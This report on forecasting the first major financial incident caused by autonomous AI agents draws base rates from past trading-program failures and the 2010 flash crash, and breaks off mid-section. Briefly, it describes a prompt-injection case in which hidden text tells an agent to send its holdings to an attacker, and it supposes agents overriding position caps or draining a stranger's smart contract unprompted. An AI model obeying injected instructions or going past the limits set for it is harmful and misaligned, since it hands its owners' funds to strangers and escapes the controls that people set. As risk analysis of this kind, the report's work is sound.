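# Forecasting the First Major Financial Incident Caused by Autonomous AI Agents

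## What would count as the first major incident

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. It is built on a large language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. In finance, agents can place trades, make payments and hold funds. In *Agents of change* (2026), Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden thinks it likely that the financial system will soon run more autonomously, with agents paying on behalf of consumers, devising and executing trading strategies, and finding weaknesses in computer systems. She warns that agents that react alike could worsen a market panic.

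Forecasting the first major incident requires a definition that an outsider could apply after the event. In this report, a major incident is a single event in which people or firms actually lose at least $100 million because of what an AI agent chose to do. Most of the terms in this definition need justification, starting with "agent".

### Agents and trading programs

An AI agent can send an exchange the same order as a trading program without a person having specified the reason for it in advance. A trading program is conventional software that places orders by fixed or statistically fitted rules. It might sell 10,000 shares of a car-parts maker at the market price because somebody once wrote the rule "sell 10,000 if the price closes below its 50-day average", and today the price did. An AI agent might send the same order because its owner told it weeks ago to keep the portfolio's risk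 moderate. The agent reads a news report about a brake recall, looks up who made the brakes, finds that company in the portfolio, rates the holding as too risky and sends the order through the broker's interface.

Gong (2026) makes much the same distinction in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, arguing that agents differ from earlier financial software in how much of the work they automate, not just in how sophisticated the model is. Older systems automated a narrow rule or a single prediction, whereas agents increasingly handle the whole process from gathering information to acting on it. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this process as a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores experience, reasons, trades and learns from the outcome. Each result feeds into the next decision, so a mistake can compound.

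*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security threats to autonomous financial agents, gives the most exact definition. Such an agent runs on one or more language models, keeps control of assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges, blockchains and other agents. The definition excludes fixed-rule trading bots, tools that wait for a person to confirm, and chatbots that only advise. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses a looser description in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). That description covers any autonomous system that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals, whether or not it holds money.

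Mao and colleagues also grade autonomy from 0 to 3. A level 0 agent advises and people act. A level 1 agent executes pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. A level 2 agent executes a broad range of transactions under a policy that people review from time to time. At level 3, people set only the goals and outer constraints. The survey concentrates on levels 2 and 3. A count of losses should also include level 1, because no one approves its routine transactions individually. Its strict limits should still make a nine-figure loss unlikely.

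Two borderline arrangements will be common. The first involves "alpha miners", which *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) distinguishes from agents that buy, hold or sell. Alpha miners search text and price data for signals that predict returns. A resulting loss should count if the signals flow straight into a trading program, because the agent has in effect chosen the trade, but not if an analyst reads the signals and decides. The second is nominal approval. A trader who authorises 400 orders with one click has not approved each of them, and Breeden doubts that a human check on every agent action is realistic.

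European law offers little help with this sorting. MiFID II, the European Union's main directive on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines such things as whether to start an order, its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) quotes that wording in *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), and on a plain reading it covers both of the sell orders above. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) adds that an order still counts as algorithmic trading if a trader signs off on it, since an algorithm set its parameters. The British rule, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, refers to decisions "according to pre-determined parameters", which fits the program well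 and the agent rather badly. A regulator could therefore blame "algorithmic trading" for a loss without settling whether an AI agent was involved.

Whether the software behind a trade was deterministic may help investigators tell if an AI agent was involved. Deterministic software produces the same order every time from the same inputs, while a language model often does not, so a replay of the day's data may fail to reproduce an agent's decision. A failed replay is a clue at best, since some conventional programs also behave randomly by design. According to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, ESMA expects firms to consider whether their trading signals come from deterministic or non-deterministic technology when they calibrate the automatic checks that block faulty orders.

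### What an order does to a market

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the unfilled offers to buy and sell, ranked by price. Suppose buyers bid $50.00 for 2,000 shares of the car-parts maker, $49.90 for another 3,000 and $49.50 for 5,000 more. The order to sell 10,000 at the market price uses up all three bids and brings in $497,200, which is $2,800 less than the shares would fetch at $50. The next seller has to accept a price below $49.50.

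Many of those bids come from market makers, firms that quote both a buying and a selling price through the day and earn the difference. Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, depends heavily on these firms staying in the market. Most of them can widen the gap between their two prices or cut their quotes when the market moves strangely, so liquidity tends to vanish just when sellers want it.

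Leverage, which means investing with borrowed money, makes falling prices more damaging. A fund that holds $100 million of shares with only $10 million of its own money loses all of that money if prices fall by 10%. Its lender will usually force it to sell before then, which pushes prices down further for everyone else. Exchanges guard against this with circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move. Firms can also use a kill switch, which immediately stops a program or agent from trading.

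Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of lending, trading and other services that run as programs, called smart contracts, on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronised. A smart contract holds assets and releases them whenever its coded conditions are met, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer. Because it cannot directly access data outside the blockchain, it relies on a price oracle, a feed that supplies market prices. If the oracle reports $5 for a token that trades at $1, a lending contract will accept the token as security at five times its worth, and the borrower can take out a loan worth more than the token and never repay it.

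### Four routes to a loss

The simplest way an agent could cause an incident is by making a mistake without any outside influence. For example, a company's treasury agent might misread an invoice for 150 million yen, about one million dollars, as 150 million dollars and pay that amount.

In manipulation, an outsider misleads the agent. Suppose someone hides a line in a token's documentation, invisible to human readers, that tells any agent to send its holdings to a certain address. A fund's agent checks the documentation before lending against the token, and it obeys. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. Mao and colleagues give an unauthorised trade as one possible result. An attacker could also mislead the agent with a false price, if the agent trusts the oracle that reports it.

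Herding can cause an incident even if no agent makes a mistake and no one intends harm. For example, if several hundred funds ran agents on the same language model, a rumour about a bank could lead all the agents to sell its bonds within a minute. Each sale might be sensible on its own, but together they would exhaust the order book. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised this concern in November 2026, when he spoke of traders relying on a small group of models trained on overlapping data (*Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, EconoTimes, 2026). He saw a similar danger in agents withdrawing deposits faster than a bank can respond.

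The last route is attack, in which somebody uses an agent to steal. A thief gives an agent the code of 500 smart contracts and tells it to look for a flaw. The agent finds one, writes the program that exploits it and empties the contract. Everything worked as the agent's owner intended. (Security researchers often use "attack" for something done to an agent. Most of the attack vectors that Mao and colleagues list would fall under manipulation here.)

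Attacks should be counted separately from the failures of agents that their owners deployed in good faith, because the two risks grow for different reasons. Losses from error, manipulation and herding depend on exposure, the amount of money that agents can move without a person's approval. Theft by agents depends on how capable the thieves' tools are and how much money is protected by weak code, and it could rise steeply even if no bank or fund ever deployed an agent. Thieves were also emptying smart contracts long before language models could help them. Attacks therefore have a long record to count from, but some thefts by agents replace thefts that a person would have committed by hand. The remedies also differ, because a kill switch doesn't help when the thief controls it. In a combined count, one large theft would be recorded as a failure of deployed agents even though it provided no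 evidence about them. Breeden's speech makes a similar distinction. She treats the cyber capabilities of AI as her most immediate concern for financial stability, and discusses trading and payments by agents under separate headings.

Some events will be hard to classify. If a thief's agent tricks a fund's agent into handing over money, the loss counts as manipulation, because the money left through an agent the fund had deployed. If an owner asks an agent for a good return and the agent, unprompted, drains a stranger's smart contract, the event counts as an error, even though the victim will see it as theft.

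### Three tests for a forecast question

A usable question has to fix the size of the loss, the way to measure it and the part the agent played.

The loss threshold here is $100 million, with $10 million and $1 billion as alternatives. The choice matters a great deal because financial losses tend to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events account for most of the total. Events above $10 million may be fairly frequent while events above $1 billion remain very rare. Losses at several firms count as one event only if they share a single trigger, so a year of small, unrelated blunders is not a major incident, however large the total.

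Realised loss is money that somebody actually lost, as opposed to a fall in market value that soon reverses. When prices drop and recover within minutes, as in the American flash crash of 2010, newspapers report the fall in the value of all shares, but investors who held on throughout have lost nothing, while those who sold near the bottom have lost money. Their loss counts in full even though the buyers made a matching gain. Trades that the exchange cancels do not count, nor does money that is returned, so the treasury agent's error would not count if the supplier returned the 150 million dollars. A lasting fall in price is harder to judge because it often reflects news that has changed what the asset is worth, in which case the agents that sold on the news did not cause the loss.

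A warning does not count as an incident, however credible it is. *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classed the Bank's warning that AI agents could set off a market meltdown as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had yet occurred. The OECD does not present such entries as its official view, but the distinction is sound.

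A loss meets the causal test if it would not have happened had the agent not chosen the action. If a manager orders the sale of an entire portfolio and an agent merely splits the order into pieces, the loss is the manager's. Manipulation meets the test even though an outsider is guilty, because the money would not have moved if the agent had ignored the hidden instruction. Herding is harder to classify because removing any one of several hundred agents would not prevent the crash, so no agent meets the test individually. The test should therefore be applied to the group, by considering whether the loss would have happened if none of these agents had sold.

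Deciding whether an event qualifies takes evidence that firms may not have kept. Agents produce written reasons for what they do, but according to *Agentic Trading*, checking that those reasons match what the system executed requires structured logs of its decisions. An official inquiry can take months. The first major incident may well be recognisable only in hindsight, perhaps after a later, better-documented one has already been called the first.

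Whether an event counts as the first major incident depends on the tests used. In a hypothetical case, an agent at a large fund misreads a headline and sells $2 billion of share-index futures, contracts that track the whole market. The market, worth $8 trillion, falls by 6% and recovers within twenty minutes. The fund sells at an average of 3.5% below the starting level and loses $70 million. Other investors' automatic orders sell $900 million at 5% below the starting level, and those investors lose another $45 million.

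| Reading of the event | Loss that counts | Over $10 million? | Over $100 million? | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised loss of everyone affected | $115 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Realised loss of the fund alone | $70 million | Yes | No | No |
| Temporary fall in market value | $480 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A manager ordered the sale and the agent only split it up | None | No | No | No |

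This report uses the definition in the top row, which the event narrowly meets. If the exchange had cancelled the other investors' trades, the total would have dropped to $70 million and the event would not have qualified. A single firm's loss, such as the broker Knight Capital's in 2012, is much easier to establish than losses scattered across many investors, so a count based on public records will probably miss some events whose damage was widely spread.

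### From past events to a probability

Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, the set of past events most like the one they are forecasting, and calculate a base rate, which is how often those events have happened per year or per unit of activity. Choosing the class takes judgement and often determines the forecast. Losses that AI agents have already caused are the closest match, but the record is very short, while the longer record of trading program failures involves a different technology. A rate per unit of activity, such as per billion dollars of exposure, works better for a fast-growing field, provided that someone has measured the activity.

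An annual rate is not yet a probability. Suppose that events arrive at an average rate of r per year, independently of one another. Cut a period of t years into n short slices, each with a chance of about rt/n of containing an event. The chance that every slice stays empty is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rt) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

P = 1 − exp(−rt)

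With an average of one event every five years, r is 0.2. Over three years, rt is 0.6 and exp(−0.6) is about 0.55, so the chance of at least one event is about 45%. The 0.6 is the average number of events, which is higher than the chance of at least one because some three-year periods contain two or more.

The formula assumes a steady rate, which is doubtful for a technology whose exposure changes from year to year. Replacing rt with the sum of the yearly rates fixes this. Rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in successive years also add up to 0.6 and give the same 45%. The independence assumption is less of a problem than it looks, because the timing of the first disaster depends only on the rate before it, not on the controls firms would surely tighten afterward.

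Two years without an event would be weak evidence that the risk is small. At a rate of 0.2 events per year, the chance of seeing none in that time is exp(−0.4), or about 67%.

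## Losses from a single firm's trading program

Firms lost money to their own faulty trading programs long before AI agents existed, and regulators have investigated the worst cases closely. None of these losses can be the first major incident, but they provide a base rate for the error route, meaning how often a trading program fails badly enough to lose $10 million or $100 million. They also show which safeguards failed.

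### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker and market maker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the router's failure in the 2013 order that settled its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

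Knight's order router, SMARS, had a function called Power Peg, which the firm stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that used to switch Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. As a result, the flag invoked the new scheme on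 seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and its staff generally didn't read them, so the fault was still in place when trading began.

Over the next 45 minutes or so, 212 customer orders reached the old code. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders for each one long after it had traded enough shares. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received this information. Knight's technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse because orders arriving there also triggered Power Peg.

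SMARS sent millions of orders, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back later. Knight's trades had moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the firm accounted for more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

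Knight Capital's shares fell by three quarters in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and the rival trading firm Getco helped to bail it out. The two companies merged in July 2013. If an AI agent had chosen those trades, the loss would have been more than four times the threshold for a major incident.

### The missing control

Several simple precautions could have prevented the loss. The SEC pointed out that a second technician might have noticed the missed server, a retest in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter, and somebody could have acted on the emails. Each would have caught this fault, but another fault could have reached the market by a different path.

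A limit at the last point before the exchange would have worked regardless of the cause. SMARS received 212 orders and sent out millions, but it had no check that compared the two. It capped how far an order's price could stray from the market, but the cap did not limit quantity and did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening.

Knight already had a suitable limit, a $2 million maximum position on the internal account where the unmatched trades accumulated, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At an even pace, that is about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have taken effect in about a second.

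Knight had a screen that displayed positions after the trades had taken place. It gave no automatic alarm and did not show position limits, so the person watching had to know them from memory. Senior staff saw the positions in the account growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

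Knight also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in its system after a weekend exercise and used it to quote prices on Monday morning. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from its other programs.

### Two program faults in one week

In August 2013 two more firms lost control of their trading programs within four days of each other. How much the errors cost depended heavily on whether the exchanges cancelled the trades.

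On 16 August 2013, a program at Everbright Securities, a large Chinese broker, bought far more shares on the Shanghai Stock Exchange than the firm intended. The firm meant to buy 80 million yuan of shares, according to China Daily's *Glitch rings regulator's alarm bell* (2013). The program sent orders for 23.4 billion yuan, of which 7.27 billion went through. China's securities regulator, quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*, blamed design defects, including a failed control on how much the program could buy.

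The buying lasted two minutes. The Shanghai Stock Exchange explained in *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* that it let the trades stand because every order had complied with its rules and cancellation would have hurt investors who had sold at the higher prices. Everbright provisionally estimated its loss at 194 million yuan, or about $32 million, according to China Daily's *Trading mishap reveals flaws in securities sector* (2013).

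Regulators later fined Everbright 523 million yuan ($85.5 million), as CNN reported in *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013). The fine does not belong in the loss, because it punished insider trading by the firm that the program's error did not make inevitable. Including it would bring the total above $100 million.

On 20 August, the American bank Goldman Sachs mistakenly sent out about 16,000 options orders in less than an hour, the SEC (2015) found. (An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price.) The bank had just introduced software to match its customers' options orders with its own provisional offers, which were not supposed to reach an exchange unless a customer's order matched them. A configuration error turned these offers into live orders, all priced at $1. About 1.5 million contracts changed hands within minutes of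 the market opening.

Goldman had automatic breakers to cut off orders that went out too fast, but its staff repeatedly lifted them before the opening and for two minutes afterwards, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. The bank lost $38 million. It could have lost $500 million if the options exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades, as The Star reported in *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). Goldman avoided a loss about the size of Knight's a year earlier because the exchanges had rules on obvious errors.

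### Typing errors

Some of the best-known losses began with manual input. Whether to count them as program faults depends on how much of the decision-making was automated.

HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, used a program that priced options from settings an employee entered before the market opened. On 12 December 2013, the employee set it to divide the days remaining on an option by 0 instead of 365. The program had no maximum buying price or minimum selling price. The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* gives an example from the court case in which HanMag could have sold an option for 32.5 points or bought it for 34.55, but the program offered to sell it at 0.51 and to buy it at 62.65.

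HanMag made 39,000 losing trades in 2 minutes and 23 seconds, according to a Korea Exchange official in PostTrade 360's *This Korean member default in 2013 is still a cautionary tale* (2025). HanMag was one of the few firms on the exchange without an automatic kill switch. It lost 46.2 billion won, or about $45 million, and had only 20 billion won of equity, according to Song's *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* (2014).

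HanMag went bankrupt, and other brokers' contributions to a common default fund helped cover its debts. Most of the firms that had profited returned their gains, but a fund in Singapore kept about 36 billion won. In 2023 South Korea's Supreme Court let it keep the money because HanMag had been grossly negligent and the courts did not accept that the fund had knowingly exploited the mistake.

At the American bank Citigroup, the program correctly followed a mistaken order. On 2 May 2022 a London trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, describes what followed in its *Final Notice* (2024) to the bank. A pop-up window showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without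 scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Blocks that a trader cannot override stopped $248 billion of the order, and the remaining $196 billion went to a program that splits orders and spreads them over the day.

Splitting the order probably saved Citigroup from losing far more than the $48 million it did, because the program had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. The bank had no absolute limit on the total value of a basket of shares in London, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. Its limit for each order was $2 billion, which was too high to be of much use. Human monitoring also failed. The desk on duty did not pass on 284 automatic alerts, and another team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had solved it.

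A person's typing error caused Citigroup's loss, so it would fail the causal test for AI agents, as would a loss from a manager's order that an agent merely split up. HanMag's case is mixed because the employee typed a wrong setting but did not order any particular trade, and the program chose the prices of all 39,000 trades. South Korea's Financial Services Commission treated the incident as a system error in *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014), and it is counted as one below.

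### The Market Access Rule

The SEC adopted a rule against this kind of failure, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, before Knight's router malfunctioned. The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. These brokers must have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would breach a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that looks wrong, or appears to duplicate another order. For example, if a broker has set itself a limit of $50 million and its positions and unfilled orders already total $48 million, its system should block an order for another $5 million, whatever the reason for the order.

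The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that firms should also be able to halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally.

Every part of the rule was in force by the end of November 2011, eight months before Knight's loss. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm complied. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and it paid $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had cost it.

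It is hard to tell whether losses as large as Knight's became rarer afterwards. The cases collected here include no later program fault that lost more than $100 million, but such faults were never common. If they occur once every twelve years on average, there is about a 42% chance of seeing none between August 2012 and the end of 2022, so their absence is almost no evidence of the rule's effect.

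The evidence is a little better for losses above $10 million. All four program faults described above happened between August 2012 and December 2013. Four in twelve years averages one every three years. At that rate, the chance of a nine-year gap such as 2014 to 2022 is exp(−3), or about 5%.

Better controls could explain the gap. South Korea, for instance, limited how far an order's price could stray from the last trade and gave its exchange the power to cancel dangerous trades. Other banks had also seen from Goldman's near miss what could happen to them. But later failures may simply have attracted less notice, because journalists and regulators were unusually alert to them just after Knight's collapse. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) also gives reason to doubt that controls improved everywhere. It shows that the regulator, part of the Bank of England, had been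 warning Citigroup about its controls for years before the trader's slip in 2022.

### A count and an annual rate

The count includes events between 2011 and 2022 in which a single firm's trading program sent orders the firm did not intend, and the firm or its creditors lost at least $10 million after any cancellations, excluding fines. The period starts in 2011 because that was the first full year after the SEC adopted its rule. It ends in 2022 because later cases are less thoroughly documented, and missing cases could be mistaken for a drop in incidents.

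| Firm and date | What went wrong | Kind of error | Duration | Realised loss | In the count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, December 2005 | Price and quantity swapped | Typing | Not established | About $330 million | No |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Old code left on a server | Program | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Yes |
| Everbright, August 2013 | Design defects, failed buying limit | Program | 2 minutes | About $32 million (provisional) | Yes |
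| Goldman Sachs, August 2013 | Provisional offers turned into live orders | Program | Under an hour | $38 million | Yes |
| HanMag, December 2013 | Wrong setting, no price limits | Mixed | 143 seconds | About $45 million | Yes |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | Amount typed in the wrong field | Typing | 14 minutes | $48 million | No |

The table includes Mizuho for scale. An employee of the Japanese broker tried to sell one share at 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares at one yen, which cost about 40 billion yen, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stock Price Plummets Due to Mistaken Entry of 1 Billion*. A manual error can evidently cost nearly as much as a broken router.

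This section excludes two recent events. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean exchange's $40B Bitcoin mistake* describes how an employee of the crypto exchange Bithumb entered a prize pool of 620,000 bitcoin instead of 620,000 won. This was a typing error that didn't involve a trading program, and the $40 billion existed only in Bithumb's internal records. The trading firm Jane Street lost $15 billion in a month, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Significant loss by major Wall Street trading firm* (2026). That is more than thirty times Knight's loss, but firms can lose enormous sums on positions they took deliberately, so it would count only if a program fault turned out to be the cause.

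Four events in twelve years is a rate of 0.33 a year, and the one larger loss gives a rate of 0.08. With so few events, the true rates could be quite different. For the larger losses, the range for the annual rate r is 0.004 to 0.40. At the lower bound, there is a 5% chance of at least one event in twelve years, so r solves 1 − exp(−12r) = 0.05. At the upper bound, there is a 5% chance of one event or none, so r solves exp(−12r) × (1 + 12r) = 0.05.

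| Realised loss | Events, 2011–2022 | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $10 million | 4 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.76 |
| At least $100 million | 1 | 0.08 | 0.004 to 0.40 |
| At least $1 billion | 0 | No estimate | Below 0.25 |

Decisions about which cases and years to include matter less than this statistical uncertainty. Adding Citigroup raises the $10 million rate to 0.42, and dropping HanMag lowers it to 0.25. Extending the window to the end of 2026 with no new cases would also give 0.25 and reduce the $100 million rate to 0.06. If the options exchanges had made Goldman honor its trades, the $100 million rate would be twice as high, at 0.17.

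Selection bias also probably makes 0.08 somewhat too high for the large losses, at least among those that became public. People draw up lists like this one because of Knight's failure, so any sensible window would have included it.

### Losses that stayed private

Smaller losses are underreported because firms have little reason to publicise their mistakes. After Everbright's trading failure, the Shanghai exchange said that order errors "huge or small, happen every day" and that only the large, influential ones attract attention. The SEC mentioned Knight's 2011 loss from test data in a 2013 order about a much larger incident.

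Citigroup lost $2.7 million in 2018 after an exchange rejected both halves of a paired trade for being too large and the bank's staff resubmitted only part of the purchase in time. In 2021 the bank switched off a check that duplicated another, and a software bug also disabled its protection against repeated orders. Its system then sent orders for a single stock at about 600 a second and had generated more than a million by the time staff cancelled them. The problem resembled Knight's, and the exchange noticed it before the bank did. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2024 notice, prompted by the basket order, describes both incidents but gives no loss for the second.

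Official reporting can reveal many more events than the news does. South Korean brokers reported 1,136 errors in their online and mobile trading services over five years, according to figures the financial regulator gave to a lawmaker (Park, 2022). Customers lost a total of 26.8 billion won, an average of about $17,000 per error. Most of these errors were not runaway programs, but they illustrate the heavy tail of such losses, since HanMag alone lost 1.7 times that total in 143 seconds.

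A loss above $100 million is much harder to hide than one of $10 million. Knight needed a rescue within days, whereas a large bank can absorb a $20 million loss in an ordinary quarter without explaining it publicly. Privately owned trading firms disclose even less. If half of the losses between $10 million and $100 million stayed private, the rate for losses of at least $10 million would be nearly 0.6 a year rather than 0.33. The figure of one half is a guess, but some losses of this size almost certainly go unreported.

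### What carries over to AI agents

Speed is also a risk with AI agents, even though a language model takes much longer than an order router to reach a decision. The model can send its decision to a trading program that acts on it immediately. HanMag's staff had less than two and a half minutes to understand what was happening, and an agent's owner might have no more time than that.

Firms can make almost the same deployment mistakes with AI agents as with older trading software. A firm that runs several copies of an agent has to keep the model, instructions and tools consistent across all of them through every update. Suppose the firm changes the "size" field in its trading tool from dollars to shares, but one copy of the agent keeps the old instructions. That copy enters 50,000, intending to spend $50,000, and buys 50,000 shares at $50 each, spending $2.5 million. This error combines Knight's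 reuse of an old flag with Citigroup's entry of an amount in the wrong field, and an intelligent agent could still make it if nobody had told it about the change.

Limits are the most useful part of the record for anyone deploying agents, because a cap on positions applies no matter why an order was sent. The agent must not be able to lift the cap. Goldman's staff switched off the breakers and Citigroup's trader clicked past the warnings, and an agent told to complete a trade might do the same. The Market Access Rule applies only to brokers sending orders to securities markets. An agent that makes payments or moves assets on a blockchain may have no broker checking its orders and no exchange able to cancel them, so an error like Goldman's could cost the full $500 million.

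These cases are a weaker guide to how easily an agent's faults would be recognised. A broken program usually repeats one conspicuous mistake, as Goldman's did when it priced every order at $1. An agent varies its behaviour, so a mistaken one might send orders of different sizes at sensible prices, each with a plausible reason attached. Everbright's case suggests this would be hard to spot, because each of its orders looked normal and the exchange could not tell at first whether the firm meant to buy. Testing is also less reliable for agents. HanMag's program would have failed every time someone told it to divide by zero, but an agent can pass a test and then fail in the same situation a day later.

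Variability also has an advantage. SMARS could not read the 97 emails about its malfunction, but an agent could have read them, looked up what Power Peg was and stopped trading before the market opened.

Every failure in the table also began inside the firm, with its code, its settings or its staff. No outsider could have made Knight's router buy shares by publishing a false news story. An AI agent acts on text that strangers write, and the record of trading programs does not show how often that will go wrong. The rates above therefore cover only errors, and a forecast needs other evidence on manipulation, herding and attack.

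## Flash crashes involving many trading programs

When one firm's trading program goes wrong, that firm usually bears most of the loss. A flash crash is a steep fall in prices within minutes, followed by a quick recovery. During one, many firms' programs react to one another, and each may be working as its owner intended. Flash crashes are therefore the closest precedent for losses from herding, and some also involved manipulation.

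### 6 May 2010

Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published a joint report on the crash about five months later. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes much of that report and adds a study of every trade in the futures market where the crash began.

Traders were nervous, and prices had been falling all day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and it trades only on an exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to the joint report, the same company had once taken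 more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using manual orders and programs that took account of price and time.

Firms tie their sales to volume so that they sell more only when others are trading more. The rule fails if the extra volume comes from traders passing the same contracts around. Suppose other investors trade B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times before a lasting buyer takes it. If the program sells S contracts a minute, the total volume is B + mS, and the program settles at the pace where S is 9% of that total:

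S = 0.09B ÷ (1 − 0.09m)

With B at 10,000, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute if each changes hands once and about 3,200 if each changes hands eight times. If each changes hands more than 11 times, sales grow every minute. This calculation is simplified, but the pace is realistic, since the actual program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute.

Much of the volume came from contracts changing hands repeatedly. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought from the fund at first but soon began selling to each other. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that the combined net holdings of these firms and the slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts,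 less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The price fell until other buyers took the rest.

Common measures of liquidity gave little warning. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an SEC official's account of the inquiry, reports that the number of bids very close to the current price stayed steady for most of the afternoon, and the gap between buying and selling prices remained narrow. But bids further below the current price were disappearing. Buyers were offering to buy about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. Less than five minutes later, the total was about 1,000.

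At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME's chairman told the US Senate that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts (Duffy, 2010). Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place until an auction set a new opening price. The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

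Individual shares hit their lowest prices after the futures began to recover. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms that normally quoted share prices then stopped quoting. They told the SEC that they had hit their own risk limits or could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Many did not want to trade even if the prices were real.

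Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman was astonished that buyers across the whole market did not put up $25 million for them at the 23% discount. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and returned to $39.51 a minute later. Shares could trade at one cent because some market makers had left placeholder bids at prices they never expected anyone to accept.

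After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40, according to the SEC's preliminary findings. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds. For example, an investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold at $17 did not.

### The dispute over causes

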